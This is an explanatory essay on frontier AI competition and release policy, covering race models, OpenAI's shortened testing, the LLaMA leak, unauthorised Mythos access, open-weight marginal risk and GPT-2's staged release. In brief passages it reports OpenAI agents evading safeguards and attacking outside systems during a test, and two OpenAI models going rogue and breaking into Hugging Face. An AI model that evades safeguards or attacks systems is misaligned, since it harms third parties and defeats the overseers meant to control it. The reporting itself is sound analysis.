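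In this setting, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. If a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and progress stays hidden for six months, the cheat gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. The 2013 result was the opposite because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race use information to judge how hard they must compete, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's setting use it to catch a cheat in time. I expect Fudenberg and Koh's setting to fit language model developers better, since they release new models every few months and react to each other's releases.

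*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. If every lab published its research findings at once, and not just its scores, they would slow to the same pace without any limit, because none could get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the danger is greatest when labs have equal capabilities, because one can still pull ahead by dropping its precautions.

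Gan's figures are illustrative, not empirical. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that labs would choose that speed. Gan also notes that, in practice, publication comes late and omits some research.

### Why markets may reward too little care

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even when they compete. If customers can tell how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one. A company that sells it anyway may lose its reputation, face lawsuits or bring regulation on itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start from these reasons in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and ask why they might be weaker for AI.

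Customers of an AI company can rarely judge a system's safety, and the company itself may not be able to measure it well. Many harms also fall on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. Lawsuits work poorly when harm is spread thinly over many people, has no clear source, or is very large. A company can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

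Drug companies also gain from being early to market, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers already punish drug companies for safety failures. On this view, competition does the most damage where rules are weak and could be fairly harmless under stronger ones.

Without such rules, careful development becomes a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Made-up payoffs for one company show how this works:

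| | The rival is careful | The rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| The company cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 3p on average, and cutting corners is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Cutting corners is better by 1, however much the company trusts its rival. If both companies reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both were careful.

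If fines or lost customers reduce the payoff from cutting corners against a careful rival from 4 to 2, the expected payoff from cutting corners is p + 1, and being careful is better whenever p, the chance that the rival is careful, is above one half. If the payoff from being the only careful company also rises from 0 to 0.5, being careful is better whenever p is above one third.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions for cooperation from this comparison. Companies are more likely to be careful if they trust each other to do the same, gain more when everyone is careful, lose less when they alone are careful, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer more when everyone cuts corners. Trust and payoffs affect each other, since a company has more reason to trust a rival whose incentives to be careful have grown stronger. Openness about plans and conduct also builds trust, so the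 secrecy that competition encourages makes cooperation harder.

Close competitors find it harder to cooperate because they have more to gain from a small advantage. Cooperation is also harder between companies that disagree about the danger, because a cautious company will expect a less worried rival to continue. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Very rapid progress could remove that protection by allowing a single round of competition to decide the outcome.

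The argument assumes an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that there may not be one. Later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes and benefit from its research, and some studies of other industries find that they often do better. Distillation gives followers in AI a particularly cheap way to do this. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how bad such scenarios could get in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

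### What happened to testing time

The best-known evidence from inside a company concerns OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for o3, a later and more capable model (summarised in The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Eight people familiar with the matter described less thorough tests with fewer resources (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

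Most of these people were anonymous, but Jan Leike, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had made a similar complaint under his own name. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that when Leike left in 2024, he said safety had come second to new products. He was in a good position to know, though he had just lost an argument with the company's leaders about priorities.

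The change at OpenAI fits the race model. The company had a comfortable lead when it tested GPT-4 and close rivals by the time it tested o3. But a shorter test isn't always worse, because a developer can automate tests it once ran by hand and reuse what it learned from an earlier model. The testers' complaints about quality are therefore stronger evidence than the number of days. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested o3 without competitors. It might have hurried anyway to please investors or to start earning money from an expensive model. The report also covers only one company at one time, and a hasty test does no harm if it misses nothing important.

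Some companies slowed down in 2026, which is evidence against a steady decline in care. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported that OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling-up of its models and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, after its AI agents evaded safeguards and attacked outside systems during a test. This response shows that a company in a close race can still give up some speed, at least after a public embarrassment. The incident alone doesn't show that OpenAI had been hasty, since unhurried tests can also go wrong.

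Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties by controlling the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

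Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction, and players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and this held across versions of the analysis. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions.

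These later findings are suggestive because they resemble the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team cuts its precautions in response to the others. But every pair in the experiment competed under the same rules, so there was no comparison group without competition. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas much of the worry about AI is about harm to other people.

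### The race to the top

Competition can also reward care. The Indian Express reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes an industry-wide slowdown and argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He cited Meta's decision to delay an AI agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more detailed case for what he calls a "Race to the Top". He means that a company can adopt a responsible practice, show that it works and use market pressure to make others follow. He stresses that he doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the company's published safety techniques, and the public can use its analyses of risk to judge the whole industry.

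Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access may be an example of one company raising another's standards, though OpenAI had also just had security incidents of its own.

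In the race model, safety only ever lowers a team's score. Amodei is in effect arguing that a safer team regains some of that loss by attracting recruits and customers. If it regained half, the follower would have to drop twice as many precautions to overtake the leader, which would let the leader be twice as safe. The average risk for two teams at enmity 1 would fall from 67% to 42%, the same as if enmity had halved. A race to the top could therefore do a lot of good without removing the pressure to cut corners, and Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Nobody has measured how much of the loss a company regains. Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand, but it comes from someone whose company benefits if people believe it.

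Amodei also concedes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead speeds up the whole field. In a reply to the essay, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. He believes that the "top" is still not safe enough, which makes this a bad trade-off. Amodei admits that a company could also set an example from second place, but thinks it would work less well. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

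Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported Amodei's statement that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Both decisions presumably cost it money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with some bold stands at substantial cost but finds other decisions deeply disappointing.

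Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already argued against trusting a well-meaning company, in a response to Amodei's first essay on pacing that September. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He compares the outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies with bank supervisors, who are there only because governments require it. Without such a requirement, he expects the evaluators to be outmatched or to end up working for the companies they check.

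Karpf's objection is strongest against relying only on companies to set a good example. It is weaker against Amodei, who asked in the November essay for legislation alongside existing liability law and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The two still disagree, largely about who should write the rules.

Recruits and customers can also reward only the care they can see. They can easily notice a published safety technique or a promise to give evaluators access, but testing time is much less visible. The public learned about OpenAI's shortened schedule because eight people talked to a newspaper, and a customer choosing between two models usually can't tell how long developers tested each one.

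## What happens when a developer loses control over who uses a model?

A rushed test does less harm if the developer can still fix what the testers missed. The developer can do this for every user only while nobody else has the weights. The consequences of losing control therefore depend mainly on whether outsiders have the weights or have only found a way to use the model.

| How control is lost | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
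|---|---|---|
| Publication: the developer puts the weights online on purpose | The weights, permanently | Publish a better version and ask people to switch |
| Leak: someone with permission to hold the weights passes them on | The weights, permanently | Ask websites to delete their copies |
| Theft: an intruder or employee copies the weights | The weights, permanently, but perhaps in few hands | Go to the police or the courts, if it notices |
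| Unauthorised access: someone uses the running model without permission | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Close the access |

A developer that publishes weights on purpose can first test how the model behaves after someone has tampered with it, but a leak or theft may involve a model that nobody prepared for release.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the models would help researchers without large computing resources take part in the field. Anyone could read the paper, but people who wanted the weights had to apply. Meta considered applications case by case from academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta restricted access to prevent misuse.

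This resembled the middle ring of access that Liang and colleagues had recommended in 2022, but every approved applicant received a complete copy of the weights, so any one of them could leak it. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of passing the files on, the chance of a leak would be 63% with 100 recipients and over 99% with 500.

On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, a download in which users copy a file from each other's computers instead of from a central website. The same day, someone proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Fortune (2023) quoted Vice as saying this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked.

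Meta tried to remove the copies, but its efforts did not stop the torrent. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, to delete its copies, and the site did. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub applied the complaint to the program and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. Copyright may not cover weights, but websites usually act on such complaints without waiting for a court to decide.

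Björkegren recounts that the market was soon full of LLaMA variants. One of the first was Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by cheaply fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. Some of this work didn't depend on the leak, since academics could apply for the weights. In April, Together AI also started rebuilding LLaMA's training data from Meta's published description, which no takedown could have prevented.

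In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread. They complained that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son in trouble asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API instead. The only actual uses of LLaMA they cited were Alpaca, which Stanford had taken offline after it gave false and troubling answers, and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. That is not much reported harm for three months of unrestricted availability, though nobody could monitor what people did with their own copies.

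On 18 July Meta (2023) released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. There is little evidence that the leak forced Meta to do so. Meta had said in March that it would continue its open research, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

### Theft and unauthorised access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that notices one may not disclose it.

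Some developers, but not all, have publicly promised to protect their models' weights against criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Developers could improve some security measures quickly, but securing the hardware supply would probably take years. Companies also lack governments' secret intelligence about threats.

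The size of a model's files gives some protection against theft. A model as large as Kimi K3, at about 1.56 terabytes, takes three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes two weeks, which gives the company more time to notice. Running such a model also takes dozens of expensive chips, so governments and rival companies could make better use of stolen weights than ordinary criminals. They would also get a more capable model than the public can download, and they wouldn't have a legitimate developer's commercial reasons to be careful with it.

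Unauthorised users have gained access to a restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat were using it on the day Anthropic announced it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic investigated and found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

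Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a security executive, David Lindner, who thought a breach was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Lindner also inferred that China must have got in already, but that is speculation. Mythos and LLaMA both show that each extra recipient gives outsiders another way to get access. With Mythos, though, Anthropic still had the weights and could shut the intruders out once it knew about them.

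Criminals also steal the API keys that identify paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist hacker who ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys, hiding among the rightful owners' traffic. Another group tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed. Anthropic said the thieves had taken the keys from its customers and had not broken into its own systems.

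### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

A developer that runs its own model can scan what users ask and close their accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automatic safeguards and staff investigations to find and ban 832 accounts that broke its rules on cyber misuse. About 560 of them had used AI for attack tools such as malware, based on the percentage in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic then used what it learned to improve the software that screens requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't learn from misuse in this way.

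Some safeguards, such as a filter that checks each request and answer, are separate from the model, so people who run the weights themselves can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. Bengio and colleagues report that it is still unclear how well newer, tamper-resistant training methods work against real attackers. Developers can also remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

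When a developer fixes a flaw in an open-weight model, the fix reaches only the people who install it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that someone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to install the fix. Companies that build products on the model also inherit its flaws. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm after someone other than the developer has modified the model. Attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

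### How much risk does a release add?

When a developer loses control over who uses a model, the extra harm depends partly on what else people can use. A criminal who can't get one model may use another, or a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging open weights by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing tools.

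A 2023 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined what someone could learn from an open model about pathogens that cause pandemics. It recommended preventing the spread of such models' weights, but it had not compared the model with the internet. When the research institute RAND and OpenAI each made that comparison, people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. Those results are now old, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

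Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. This example applies them to phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The existing defences in step 3 come from Kapoor and colleagues, and the other answers are illustrative.

1. Identify the threat, including who is behind it. Take a small gang that sends fraudulent emails to thousands of people.
2. Assess the existing risk. Gangs sent such emails long before language models, and they can also misuse closed models, as the senators noted of ChatGPT in 2023.
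3. List the existing defences. Email providers scan messages and senders' network traffic, and operating systems warn users about malware. Much of this works whoever wrote the text.
4. Estimate the marginal risk. Open weights add little if the gang only needs good prose, since a fraudulent email can look like an ordinary business letter and a closed model may well write it. They add more if a closed developer would have noticed thousands of similar requests and banned the gang.
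5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. Email providers can use AI in their filters, and employers can issue login keys that don't work on fake websites. It is harder to stop a message that simply persuades someone to make a payment.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate in step 4 assumes that the model writes the emails and people do everything else.

The most capable attackers now use models for more than writing. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected Russian spies who used Claude to register web addresses, set up servers, send phishing emails and check which ones had worked. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions. A ban sets such a group back more than a gang that only wants better prose, because the group relies on the model for much of its work. Developers can't ban users of open-weight models, so the marginal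 risk of releasing weights grows as models become able to do more of the work, even if the emails are no more convincing.

The framework isn't designed to favour one side. Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low for software that searches for security flaws, at least in 2024, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, against which they saw few good defences.

A more serious weakness is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the existing risk, each looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Bengio and colleagues make the same point without the numbers. A developer could deal with this by also comparing each release with the risk at a fixed date.

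### Does the balance shift towards attackers?

Seger and colleagues accept that publishing the source code of ordinary software has usually helped defenders more than attackers, but they expect the reverse for highly capable models. People with the weights can remove safeguards, train in new dangerous abilities, and learn about weaknesses that would otherwise be hard to find. Programmers can often fix a software bug directly, but research into a model's flaws is slow and expensive, and even a well-understood flaw may have no simple fix. Any fix that is found may not reach everyone.

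They thought in 2023 that models were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They proposed holding back the weights of some future models at first, and perhaps publishing them later when society had better defences. Until then, developers could give researchers and auditors controlled access.

Seger and colleagues agree with Kapoor and colleagues on two points. Both groups warn that a low marginal risk today doesn't prove that the risk will stay low, and both want rigorous assessments. They disagree about what to do before good evidence exists. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers who warn of a risk to show that open weights add to it, and ask governments to consider the downsides of restrictions. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the danger before they publish.

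Seger and colleagues make the stronger argument about the most capable models, because a developer can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo a harmful release. Delaying has less of an advantage if somebody else is about to publish similar weights. A developer that holds back for three months before a rival's release gives the world three months to prepare, which might help a lot with repairing software but very little with defences that take longer to build.

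### Evidence from tests and from misuse

Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure the worst case by fine-tuning them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. Bengio and colleagues report that the altered models did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "high" capability and did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered.

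This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses bad requests. But OpenAI set the threshold, did the work and wanted to release the models. It could also try only the methods known at the time, and people may later find ways to make the same weights more capable. Outsiders can at least repeat the experiment, which they couldn't do if the weights were closed.

Most of the detailed evidence of real misuse comes from closed models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company found such methods spreading to criminals and lone activists. Suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to rebuild their malware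 whenever security software recognised it. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole over a terabyte of data from one technology company. In another case, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic banned accounts, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with the authorities. By then the attackers had often done a great deal of damage, so control over a model doesn't guarantee that a developer can prevent misuse. Control mostly limits how long misuse lasts and helps investigators understand it. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. This suggests that the safeguards work, but there may have been misuse that Anthropic didn't detect.

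Anthropic can see what happens on its own service, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with the developer. Known cases of misuse therefore can't establish that closed models are misused more than open ones. Investigators also may not know which kind of model was used in an attack. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company could not tell at first whether the agent ran on a closed model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight one. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) later reported that the models involved were OpenAI's own.

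Attackers' choices give a hint about marginal risk. Some stole access to Claude even though they could have downloaded other models for free. Anthropic explains that a stolen key can be resold, provides computing power at the victim's expense and makes the attack look like the victim's activity. A better model may also attract them. Open weights were therefore not yet a full substitute for these attackers, but attackers who found them good enough would not appear in Anthropic's records.

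Misuse of open weights is easier to see with image models than with language models, because victims and journalists come across the results. The senators noted in their letter that people had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of real people. Such a model can run on a good home computer, and it can do harm even if it is far less capable than the most advanced models.

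### What people gain from open weights

A developer can't withdraw open weights once they are released, which makes them risky but also dependable. Customers of a closed model have to adapt when its developer changes or withdraws it, but a hospital or government that builds on a downloaded model doesn't depend on a foreign company's future decisions. Users can also decide what the model should and shouldn't do, within the terms of its licence. Kapoor and colleagues count this spread of decision-making among the main benefits of open weights, though the same freedom lets a criminal remove safeguards.

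Researchers need a model's weights for many experiments, such as testing how easily people can remove its safeguards. With more people examining a model, someone is more likely to find its flaws. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let communities with little money adapt a model to a minority language, or to work such as legal drafting and medical notes, without paying for a training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research needs more than the weights, and that open developers often publish too little documentation to support it.

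Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. Björkegren cites two papers that found prices 70–90% below those of equally capable closed models. Any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price. Users get this saving only where an equally capable open model exists. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will do much to reduce the concentration of power among chipmakers and computing providers.

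The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the value of both privacy and independence. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the passwords and keys in the record never left the company.

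Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an attack, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models. Seger and colleagues' alternative, controlled access for approved users, could have prevented the blocked requests if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. The company would still have had to send the attacker's tools and its own stolen passwords to an outside provider during an emergency.

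## What did the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 show?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it can publish a weaker version first and watch how people use it. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019, which was the first deliberate test of a release norm for language models. At the time, machine-learning researchers normally published a trained model along with its paper.

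OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. It was a larger version of the company's previous model, with more than ten times as many parameters (also called weights) and more than ten times as much training data. GPT-2 could continue a news story for a page or more without becoming obviously incoherent. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

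*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. OpenAI published a paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and code for generating text, but withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

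### How the stages worked

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of the nine months that followed.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector and part of the training data |
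| August | 774 million | A first report and a model legal agreement for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The February announcement did not promise any later stages. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, notes that it looked like a plan for partial release and that OpenAI first called the policy "staged release" in May. A senior employee told Shevlane that colleagues had worried about releasing the model before the US elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to break the habit of publishing everything, and to do so while the stakes were still fairly low. They had seen Google researchers mention the possibility of generating long, realistic articles, so they hurried the announcement to shape the discussion before Google did.

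Between stages, OpenAI gave four research partners access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how readily people believe the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. Under the standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research. It had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, which gave it a limited veto over research on its own model. Each agreement took a lot of negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a shared system could vet researchers once and give them access to several models.

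OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but only a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. This kind of monitoring can catch amateurs and perhaps moderately skilled programmers who build spam tools. It is much less likely to catch a state, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

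### Could people or software spot the text?

OpenAI tested a simple detector on an even mix of GPT-2's text and human writing, where guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Accuracy on the largest model rose to 93% when each word was drawn from only the 40 most likely options, which makes the text more predictable. But an attacker can use whichever setting is hardest to detect. The stronger detector that OpenAI published in November was right about 95% of the time on the largest model.

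When few posts are machine-written, most of the posts flagged by a detector with 95% accuracy will be human. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector is right about 95% of both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts will be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, that share would rise to 91%. In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

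The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, and the resulting models soon produced text with the vocabulary of each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to identify as machine-written. But the detector almost never flagged human writing in the small sample they tested, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

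Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. In an early study, a person picked out GPT-2's better samples, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The researchers then ran a test without human selection. They gave each model the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 300 stories, and showed one story to each of 200 readers per model. Readers judged whether the story was believable, accurate and clear, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

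| Model | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and in November OpenAI said the small increase made it more inclined to release the largest. But most of the total rise, 0.65 points out of 0.84, came with the 774 million model, which OpenAI had already published in August. Kreps and McCain reported this comparison in October. Judging a release by its marginal risk, as OpenAI did, is a weak test when each release becomes the baseline for the next. The average also matters less to a propagandist who picks the best stories. The largest model got perfect marks from 19 readers and the next largest from 14, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

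### Replications and imitators

Staged release delays the spread of a model only while nobody else publishes an equivalent. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had used free computing power from Google and spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. *The hacker learns to trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Leahy at length, reports that an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but he changed his mind after a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but he came to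 think that researchers must be able to delay a release for safety without ridicule or damage to their careers, and he wanted that custom in place before anyone built something truly dangerous.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, which his *Addendum* (2019) describes as far weaker than OpenAI's. On one test of word prediction it scored 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63. The score is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. A commenter on LessWrong called his decision purely symbolic, and Leahy apparently agreed.

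In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a working replication. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had no previous experience of language modelling, yet their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. They had also tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. OpenAI could rarely find out how far other replications had got, so coordination depended on which groups managed to talk to each other.

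Other developers followed OpenAI's example and limited what they released. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect such text. At first they shared the weights of the larger versions only with researchers who emailed them, then published everything some months later. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. Hugging Face also kept some of its models private.

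The GROVER team had published its training code, and the Brown students adapted that code to rebuild GPT-2. So a developer can delay releasing its own model's weights and still help someone else publish a copy of a rival's model. By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

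### Publicity, science and futility

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that some suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI". GPT-2 used familiar methods, and one researcher joked online that it had become dangerous because it beat the previous record on a prediction test by 0.8 points. Shevlane explains that this suspicion is hard to escape because a powerful new ability is a reason for both alarm and credit, so a laboratory that warns about its own model is also praising it. Crootof, a law professor, proposed that a developer which withholds a model should still disclose what the model can do and why it is being withheld, so that others can judge the developer's reasons, and OpenAI largely did this.

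The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, replied to the critics in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He argued that showing something is possible may matter more than any technical novelty. That is a good answer to the charge that GPT-2 was nothing special, but it also means that OpenAI gave away something important just by announcing the model.

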